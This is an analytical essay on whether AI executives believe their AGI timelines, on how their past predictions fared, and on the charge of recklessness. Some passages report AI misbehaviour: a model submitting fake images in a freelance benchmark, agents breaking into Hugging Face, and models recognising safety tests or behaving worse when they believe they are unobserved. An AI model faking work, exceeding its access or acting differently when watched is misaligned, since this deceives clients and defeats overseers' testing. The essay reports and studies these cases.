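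The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers also used an economic model to calculate the US economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees, and the latter is far above any rate a rich country has experienced in normal times.

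Amodei's own staff would be the people most likely to notice if his forecasts were just a story for investors, and most of them appear to expect something similar to what he predicts. However, they were answering their employer's questions, and many presumably own shares in the company. A Nobel-level discovery is also a lower bar than Amodei's "powerful AI", so an employee could expect one such discovery by 2030 and still think his dates were far too early.

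The selection effect already described could produce much of the gap, because a company that attracts believers in AGI would employ many of them even if the evidence for AGI were poor. Their belief would be sincere, but it would add almost no evidence beyond the belief of the founders who chose them.

The other explanation is that the staff know something the public does not. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People who work like this have good reason to expect more from AI than people who use it only occasionally. Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They found that people who expected AI to do more of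 their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seemed to have similar views of how AI affects the economy but different experience of using it.

Experience doesn't explain everything, because the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. They disagreed about how much time it saves. Among the staff, 59% said that it cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. So the employees may know better than the public how useful AI already is, but they can't infer from that alone how fast it will improve. Anthropic could separate selection from experience by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If most already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they start, they didn't get that expectation from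 working there.

The mixture of staff is also changing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company made up of true believers, "IPO hopefuls" who want to profit from its shares, and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. As more people join for the money, the survey may become a better test because fewer respondents will have joined out of conviction, though they will also have more reason to talk up the shares.

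Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence of belief than a questionnaire answer. He left Anthropic in September 2026, weeks before it sold shares to the public, because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that people might be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. An employee who leaves at that point can forfeit unvested shares, and attacking a former employer can hurt a career.

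Coxon's departure is evidence only of his own beliefs. His report that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press is useful because he heard them firsthand, and Hubinger, who stayed and had no grievance, agreed with him about the danger. But Coxon was one researcher, and far more stayed. That doesn't show they are less frightened, since they may instead think they can do more good from inside or be waiting for their shares.

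### Choices that cost something

The early employees of OpenAI gave up a great deal of money to work on AGI at what was then a non-profit. Brockman's emails of February 2016 put the founding team's salary at $275,000, plus a small stake in Y Combinator. One co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. They must have thought AGI was possible and that it mattered who built it, but their choice is little evidence of when they expected it.

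Altman made a larger financial choice. When he sent Musk the terms of OpenAI's new for-profit arm in August 2018, he said that he did not plan to take any shares. He wrote that he was not doing it for the money, but that if OpenAI turned out to be building "something valuable" that was not AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity then". In October 2022 he told Musk that he still had none. The exception suggests that he saw AGI and a profitable business as separate outcomes and cared more about the first. But he also had a reason to say this to Musk, a donor who disliked the new structure. And he may have forgone shares because he preferred power to money, which is roughly what Brockman and Sutskever had suspected.

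In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that this ended hopes for a very large offering. Altman was giving up, for the moment, a way of raising money that Anthropic was about to use.

OpenAI gives up less than it seems to by delaying its share sale. It can sell the shares later, perhaps for more. Until then it avoids the scrutiny of a public sale, including having to describe its risks to investors in a formal document, as Anthropic did. Altman also announced the delay while lawmakers were demanding action on AI, and Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks proposed a harder test. He dared OpenAI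 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Delaying a share sale while training the next model at full speed would fail that test, but OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer and autumn.

Meanwhile, the industry continued the spending on computing that Sanders had pointed to in the Senate. That spending shows that the executives expect AI to be worth a lot. Whether it also shows that they expect AGI depends on how much the computers could earn without it. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion. If ordinary products such as coding assistants would bring in $120 billion, the company should build it whatever its chief executive thinks about AGI.

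Now suppose ordinary products would bring in only $60 billion, but the total would be $300 billion if AGI arrived while the chips were still useful. If the chance of that is *p*, the company's expected revenue is 60 + 240*p* billion dollars, which covers the data center's $100 billion cost when *p* is one in six. A chief executive who builds on these terms has shown that he puts the chance of AGI in that period at about 17% or more, but not that he thinks it likely. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to give a much higher break-even chance before spending could support the "very strong chance" of powerful AI within a few years that Amodei describes.

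Microsoft has spent heavily on data centers even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, isn't worried about AGI. Much of the money the industry spends belongs to investors, so the spending reflects their hopes as much as the executives'. An executive may also spend simply because he fears losing customers to a rival.

The spending also doesn't disprove that the executives are afraid. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead over rivals to do safety research. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, but a company following it would buy as many chips as one that had no fear of AI.

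### Belief in danger and belief in a date

There is good evidence that executives believe AI could be catastrophic. Altman and Musk said so in public before OpenAI existed and repeated it in private. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in technology. These warnings are unlikely to be a sales pitch, because they began so early and Altman left them out when he addressed the Senate. There is much less reason to trust the probabilities executives give. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" may reflect what an executive knows more honestly than Amodei's 25%, and no private document shows where Amodei's figure comes from.

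There is also good evidence that OpenAI's founders believed somebody could build AGI and that whoever did would have enormous power. They quarrelled over who should control AGI and took lower pay to work on it.

The evidence that executives believe in their particular dates is patchier. It is strong for Legg, who gave his date before he had a company and has kept to it. Musk and Sutskever were at least as optimistic in private as executives are in public, which suggests that they were sincere, and also that sincere people in this industry expect things too soon. Altman had no near date until he had a company. Amodei warned in July 2023 that models might be able to do very dangerous things in science within two or three years, but Anthropic was two years old by then. His staff's expectations make it more likely that he means his current dates, and Hassabis's fairly detailed explanation of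 his own dates makes it more likely that he means them too. Still, no firm evidence rules out that either man is misstating his date by a few years.

A campaigner can therefore say with some confidence that Altman thinks superintelligence is dangerous, but with less confidence that he privately expects it by 2028. In 2015 he did not think the case for regulation needed a predicted date for superintelligence. He wrote that many people accepted that superhuman machines would be very dangerous but assumed they were impossible or very far off, and he called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

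## How much urgency remains without the executives' word

A legislator who ignored AI executives' forecasts would still have evidence about when AGI might arrive. Independent forecasters publish their own dates, and researchers measure how much paid work AI can do. She could also check how the executives' earlier predictions turned out, since the dates for several have passed.

### Predictions that have come due

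At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do and how to design it.

He was wrong about the industry as a whole. Three estimates, made with different methods, all fall far below 90%. DX, a firm that tracks software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code (code added to a shared codebase) AI had written. The average answer was 22% in late 2025 and 27.4% in early 2026 (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, 2026). Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI supported about a third of new American software functions by the end of 2024. In December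 2026, Amplifying (2026) found visible traces of an AI agent in 17.8% of a sample of public code submissions, though agents can leave no trace.

On a more charitable reading, Amodei's prediction was only about Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged, although a few teams had reached 90%. Amodei had recently told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Journalists mostly reported that claim, but when Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams".

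The Redwood author expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders also quote 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

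Amodei therefore foresaw an enormous change at his own company, but expected it at least eight months too soon. The Redwood author guessed that a sceptic like himself would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", a modest margin that means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei gave it. Amodei's larger mistake was about everyone outside his company. People at a frontier company can easily assume that the whole economy is about to do what their colleagues already do. This mistake would badly distort a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, but it matters less to a forecast of when some laboratory will first build AGI.

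Altman's dated prediction did better. In an October 2025 livestream, he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

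By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. An intern needs supervision too, so these figures are compatible with OpenAI's announcement. Still, Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company was using its own metrics. OpenAI also chose the goal, and Altman had only called it "plausible", so he could hardly have been proved wrong. The system planned for March 2028 will be a harder test, because it would set its own research questions.

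Musk has the worst record of the three. In 2020 he expected AI to be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. AGIRecord, a website that tracks missed AGI dates, marks that prediction as incorrect. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and another chief executive offered $10 million, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk's worst predictions*.

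The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored that forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. By then, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), Musk thought his company might reach AGI as soon as 2026. During 2025 he had also said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain. Musk's date is nearly always next year, so a listener learns almost nothing from his forecasts, as with the executive in the earlier Bayesian example who predicts AGI whatever the facts are.

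The blogger found that most of the predictions about 2025 she scored had overestimated AI. But she pointed out that striking predictions about the near future tend to come from people who expect rapid progress, so her sample was bound to be unbalanced.

### What outside forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

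Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which is about 20% overall. The overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that experts expect AGI by 2050.

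The panel's definition is also stricter than most executives' definitions. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as a human, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The word "every" matters most, because the date depends on the hardest occupation. A system that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre architect would not qualify, though it might well meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most economically valuable work". Hassabis's standard, which covers all human cognitive abilities, is probably as strict as the panel's, so his forecast of two to three years conflicts most directly with the panel's.

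Other forecasters give earlier dates. *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* reviews a well-known 2024 essay on AGI and gives the February 2026 forecast from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of about 2,000 people. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the research group AI Futures Project, reports the answers to the group's forecasting survey for 2025.

| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
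|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, if it comes before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
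| AI Futures Project's survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 50% by 2030 |

Different definitions can't explain all of this disagreement, since the AI Futures milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's but its date is twenty years earlier. The respondents also differ, and people who enter an AI forecasting contest for fun probably expect more from AI than most economists do. These forecasts also aren't fully independent of the executives, because people who forecast AI as a hobby have certainly read Amodei.

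Accuracy over one year is no guide to whose AGI forecast to believe. In the AI Futures survey, people predicted both AI's progress during 2025 and the date of human-level AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Outside experts have underestimated AI progress on some important questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An OpenAI model did so in 2026. The experts were clearly not expecting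 this within a year, although an event with a 60% chance by 2040 may happen early. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

The spring 2026 survey was going out of date before it closed. Its expert panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

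The panel also could not have known about that Millennium Prize proof or, two months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to say how much such news would change a forecast about every office occupation, since proving theorems is only one kind of office work. But over the previous nine months, both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel had already raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, the experts now gave an 11% chance that its effects by then would be comparable to the rise of human beings, and a further 24% chance that they would be comparable to agriculture.

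### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on tasks closer to paid work than a mathematics contest is. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a data company, published it in October 2025. They collected 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. The AI gets the client's instructions and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

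At the launch, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A later one reached 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its announcement of Fable 5.2.

Some of the improvement came from spending more money and organising the agents better. In the July test, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had up to $150 to spend on each project, while its competitors had $50. Anyone forecasting the next model should separate the gains due to the model from those due to the set-up around it, even though a customer who wants the job done won't care about the difference.

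Human reviewers were essential. The AI reviewers that the researchers tried overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, and only someone who opened the file could tell they were fake.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on one project for every 39 it failed. Thirteen months later the best model succeeded on about seven for every ten it failed, so the odds of success had risen by a factor of about 27. If they rose by the same factor again, the score would be about 95% by the end of 2027. That isn't guaranteed, because the projects AI has already learned to do are presumably the easier ones, and bigger budgets can't keep producing the same gains forever.

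Even a score of 95% on the index would not amount to AGI. Every project on it comes with written instructions and the necessary files, and ends when the client accepts the work. Most jobs, by contrast, involve deciding what needs doing, remembering what went wrong last year and dealing with colleagues. Much office work, such as running a department or defending a client in court, has no counterpart on the index.

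Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier test of this kind, in February, AI failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the institute's requirements on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to rewrite it, so this result doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the jobs. The researchers also warned that ordinary benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, partly because their makers choose tasks that are easy to grade.

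These measurements don't give a date for AGI, but they make it harder to believe that AI can only pass examinations, which was a reasonable thing to think when it was failing 97.5% of freelance projects. Given what has happened since May, a legislator who had never heard of Amodei could reasonably think the panel's 2050 is somewhat too late, and put the chance of something most people would call AGI by 2030 at around one in four, as Metaculus did in February. That is a much slower forecast than "one to two years", but a one in four chance is still far too high to ignore.

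### The price of a borrowed date

When an executive's date passes, people make fun of him. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade its own maker's prediction about code, and got back "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, an article from the same month, judged it "Not even close". The article also made the prediction sound sillier than it was by claiming that Amodei had thought AI might write essentially all code within three months, when he had said twelve.

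At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and acknowledged that if progress stopped, people might spend ten years laughing at him. If the forecast failed, he would still have built a very valuable company, but a campaigner who had repeated his date to a legislator would have gained nothing and would need to go back to the same legislator the following year.

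ControlAI will soon face this problem. One of its campaign pages quotes Amodei's remark that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027. In 2025 Anthropic went further, saying it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", which is now. People will probably disagree about whether that prediction has come true. Some may cite the Riemann hypothesis and say it nearly has, while others may point to the freelance projects that Claude still can't finish. A year ago, the Redwood author worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake about this date. He thought this would be dangerous as well as embarrassing, because the company's plan for preventing catastrophe depends partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

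The same author shows that someone can sound the alarm without relying on the executives' dates. His median forecast for AI fully automating research engineering at the leading company was the start of 2032, well after Anthropic's date for powerful AI. Yet he put the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, and thought society was dramatically underprepared. His warning would not be discredited if powerful AI had not arrived by the spring of 2027.

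Near dates may also be the wrong thing to stress to the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked ordinary Americans some of the questions it had put to experts, and only 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the country over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. But the public expected slower progress. The median member of the public thought AI would reliably do software tasks that take an expert eight hours by 2037, while the median expert said 2030. People like these need little persuading that AI could do harm, but they doubt that it will happen soon, and a prominent date that fails would give them another reason to doubt it. It is uncertain how much trust a campaigner would lose over a missed date, and she may lose little if she had presented it as somebody else's guess.

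### Whether a modest chance is enough

A campaigner could argue from a probability instead of the executives' dates. She could say that if there is a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030, and AGI might kill everyone, people should stop building it until they know more, just as they buy fire insurance even though their houses probably won't burn down.

Some invented numbers help show why this is persuasive. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 25%, the chance that it then kills everyone is 10%, and a pause would give safety researchers time to remove a fifth of that danger. The pause would cut the risk of extinction by 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.2, or half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 40 million lives, which would justify a very expensive pause.

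But the calculation hardly depends on AGI being near. If the chance of AGI by 2030 were only 1%, the pause would still save the equivalent of 1.6 million lives. At 0.1%, it would save 160,000. Somebody could have given those odds in 1996 and demanded a halt to AI research, which would have protected nobody and deprived the world of thirty years of useful software. The argument supports a pause in every year, so it doesn't help much in choosing when to pause.

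The best reply is that waiting was an obvious alternative to a pause in 1996. Researchers had nothing resembling AGI to make safe, and governments could expect to see it coming. What matters is therefore the chance that AGI arrives too soon for anyone to stop it, not the chance that it ever arrives. Spread evenly over the years, the expert panel's forecast works out at between 1 and 2% a year and the Metaculus forecast at about 7%, compared with close to zero in 1996.

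Governments also can't pause AI overnight. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic notes that the inspection systems behind arms treaties took decades to build, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. If an international pause took five years to arrange, the chance of AGI arriving first would be about 8% at the panel's annual rate and 30% at Metaculus's. Either is a good reason to start now on building the means to pause, such as a way to check what other countries are training. Building them would cost far less than a halt.

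The case for halting immediately needs more support, because a halt does some harm every year it lasts, including through any medical treatments it delays, and it reduces the danger only if people use the time well. Someone who thinks the annual chance is 7% and that safety research is badly behind could reasonably accept that harm, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% might prefer to prepare and keep watching.

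The campaigner can show that her argument depends on timing by saying in advance what would change her mind. If she would have agreed to wait had AI still been finishing only 2.5% of freelance projects after five years, then the rise to 41.3% in thirteen months is a real part of her case. If she would have wanted a pause anyway, her argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and she doesn't need anyone's forecast.

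## The charge of recklessness and the executives' defences

A campaigner with other evidence that AI is dangerous can make that case without the executives' forecasts, but she needs the forecasts to accuse the executives of recklessness, which depends on what someone believed when he acted. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. An inventor who sincerely thinks his machine is harmless may be negligent, but he isn't reckless.

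The charge against the head of an AI company has four parts:

1. He believes that the AI he is building could well cause a catastrophe.
2. He believes that it is only a few years away.
3. He knows that nobody has a reliable way to control it.
4. He builds it anyway, without the consent of the people it could harm.

His forecast matters to the second part. If AGI were forty years away, he could keep working and reasonably expect someone to find a way to control it in time. Each time he moves his forecast earlier without a better method of control, the case against him gets stronger.

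Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, made the charge of recklessness at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said governments were letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Yudkowsky and Soares make the same charge in *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It). They point out that inventors such as Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, have often harmed themselves with their own inventions. Midgley had persuaded himself that something dangerous was safe. Many heads of AI companies, by contrast, acknowledge the danger and talk about reconciling themselves to it. Musk did so in July 2025, just after releasing a new model. He thought AI would most likely be good, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive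 to see it happen."

### How well the charge fits Amodei

Amodei has said more about the danger than any other serving chief executive, and most of the case against him rests on his own words. At an event in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". These figures leave no room for anything in between, so he can hardly have meant them as careful estimates. He also did not say that "really, really badly" meant extinction. In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he had put the risk of AI going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". Still, no regulator would let an aircraft fly with even a 10% chance of crashing.

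He also satisfies the second part. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, and in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

He concedes much of the third. In his January essay he called AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control" and said that training them was more an art than a science. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise. He is relying on somebody finding a reliable method of control before anyone needs it.

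A surgeon can perform an operation that has a 25% chance of killing the patient without being reckless, provided that the patient would be worse off without it and has agreed to it. In their defence, the executives mostly argue that humanity would be worse off if they stopped. If so, the risk could be justifiable, but nobody has asked the public for its consent.

Amodei himself uses the word "reckless". In September he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He and his critics disagree about how fast is too fast. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, thought the company was already moving too fast. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI inadequate to the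 pressure under which researchers do it, but did not call it fake.

### Others would build it anyway

In January Amodei argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast". He thinks the recipe is little more than data and raw computing power, and so simple that somebody was probably bound to find it once the transistor existed.

Russell accepts part of this defence. He told the news agency AFP that he believed each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm", but that none could do so alone, because competitors would take his place and his investors would remove him. Krueger told the Canadian committee much the same, adding that executives generally don't believe anything can defuse the race.

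Amodei may have conceded more than he intended with the word "nearly". If the leading company stops, the frontier stays where it is until another company catches up, and rivals lose a competitor whose releases they have to match. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and that before its share sale it was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Its exit would have much more effect than that of a company in fifth place. Karpf also denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that laws can change what is profitable.

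Another weakness is that every company in the race can offer the same excuse. A careless company can say as truthfully as a careful one that its rivals would carry on without it, so nobody can use the excuse to judge which companies are behaving well. It does give all of them a reason to want a law that binds everyone.

Amodei's view of what is possible has also changed quickly. In January he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought a slight moderation was possible. By September he was proposing a coordinated slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building more AI and the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the whole internet. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. In November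 Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But because he heads the leading company, what he calls infeasible depends partly on what he and his rivals have been willing to support, and that changed within days in September.

### Authoritarian states would take the lead

Amodei argues that if every AI company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He would rather deny them advanced chips, which he thinks could slow them by a few years, and let the democracies use that lead to build AI more carefully.

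In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, says he thinks America's lead over China is far too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, also wants global limits, and wants them to cover developing powerful AI as well as releasing it.

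Past negotiations give some support to Amodei's pessimism. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that AI rules only work when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement seemed very difficult. "Just look at climate," he said. However, the governments that refused to sign the summit's statement on safety were those of two democracies, the United States and Britain.

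The defence also assumes that whoever builds powerful AI will be able to control it. A dictator with an obedient "country of geniuses" is a frightening prospect, and a good reason for a democracy to build one first. But if nobody can control the AI, it hardly matters who builds it. Amodei worries about both possibilities and writes of a "genuine tension" between building carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. He has not said how much of his 25% comes from each, though the strength of this defence largely depends on the answer.

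### The benefits are large

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down.

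He is right that a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI prevented half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the eight billion people alive. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

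Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He has put that risk at 25%, so a great reduction must be many times larger than 0.4 points, even if extinction is only part of the 25%. So on his own premises, the benefits don't justify refusing a short delay, and he no longer refuses one.

The deaths caused by delaying medical advances are a better objection to a long ban than to a short pause. On the same assumptions, a fifty-year ban would lead to 1.5 billion deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 19 percentage points to offset them. Someone who agrees with Amodei about medicine could therefore consistently support a two-year pause and oppose a permanent ban.

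### The risk depends on how people build it

In November Amodei complained that people imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on developers' choices about how to train a model, what safeguards to give it, how thoroughly to look inside it and whether to hold it back when something seems wrong. He wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

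This can be consistent with his estimate of 25%, although the two seem to conflict. If good choices would leave a 2% risk of disaster and bad ones a 50% risk, an overall estimate of 25% would mean that he expects the bad choices almost half the time. On that reading, his estimate is mostly a forecast of how people, including those who work for him, will behave.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this view without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect competence and moderate caution to be enough for superintelligence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go much further in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence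 with methods like the present ones. If they are right, the outcome would be the same whether the company that built it was careful or careless.

Amodei had already answered this kind of argument in January. He thinks such pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" about incentives for proof, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it fail. Experiments on present models can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect a far more capable system to have options that today's models lack. Amodei himself reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe nobody was evaluating it. These results make testing less reliable, and he relies on testing as one of the choices that keep the risk small.

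His choices are also fair grounds for judging him. In November he announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that a company doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

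After the September essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow to 50 when he ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The comparison assumes that the car can stop safely, which Amodei denies because of the drivers behind him. His objection is a reason for caution about stopping, but it doesn't make a two-week slowdown more substantial.

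### A careful company in the race

Amodei's most distinctive defence is that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic is supposed to show by example that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

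His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that rivals have adopted parts of Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of values. These are his own observations, but companies competing for a few thousand researchers quite plausibly care what those researchers want.

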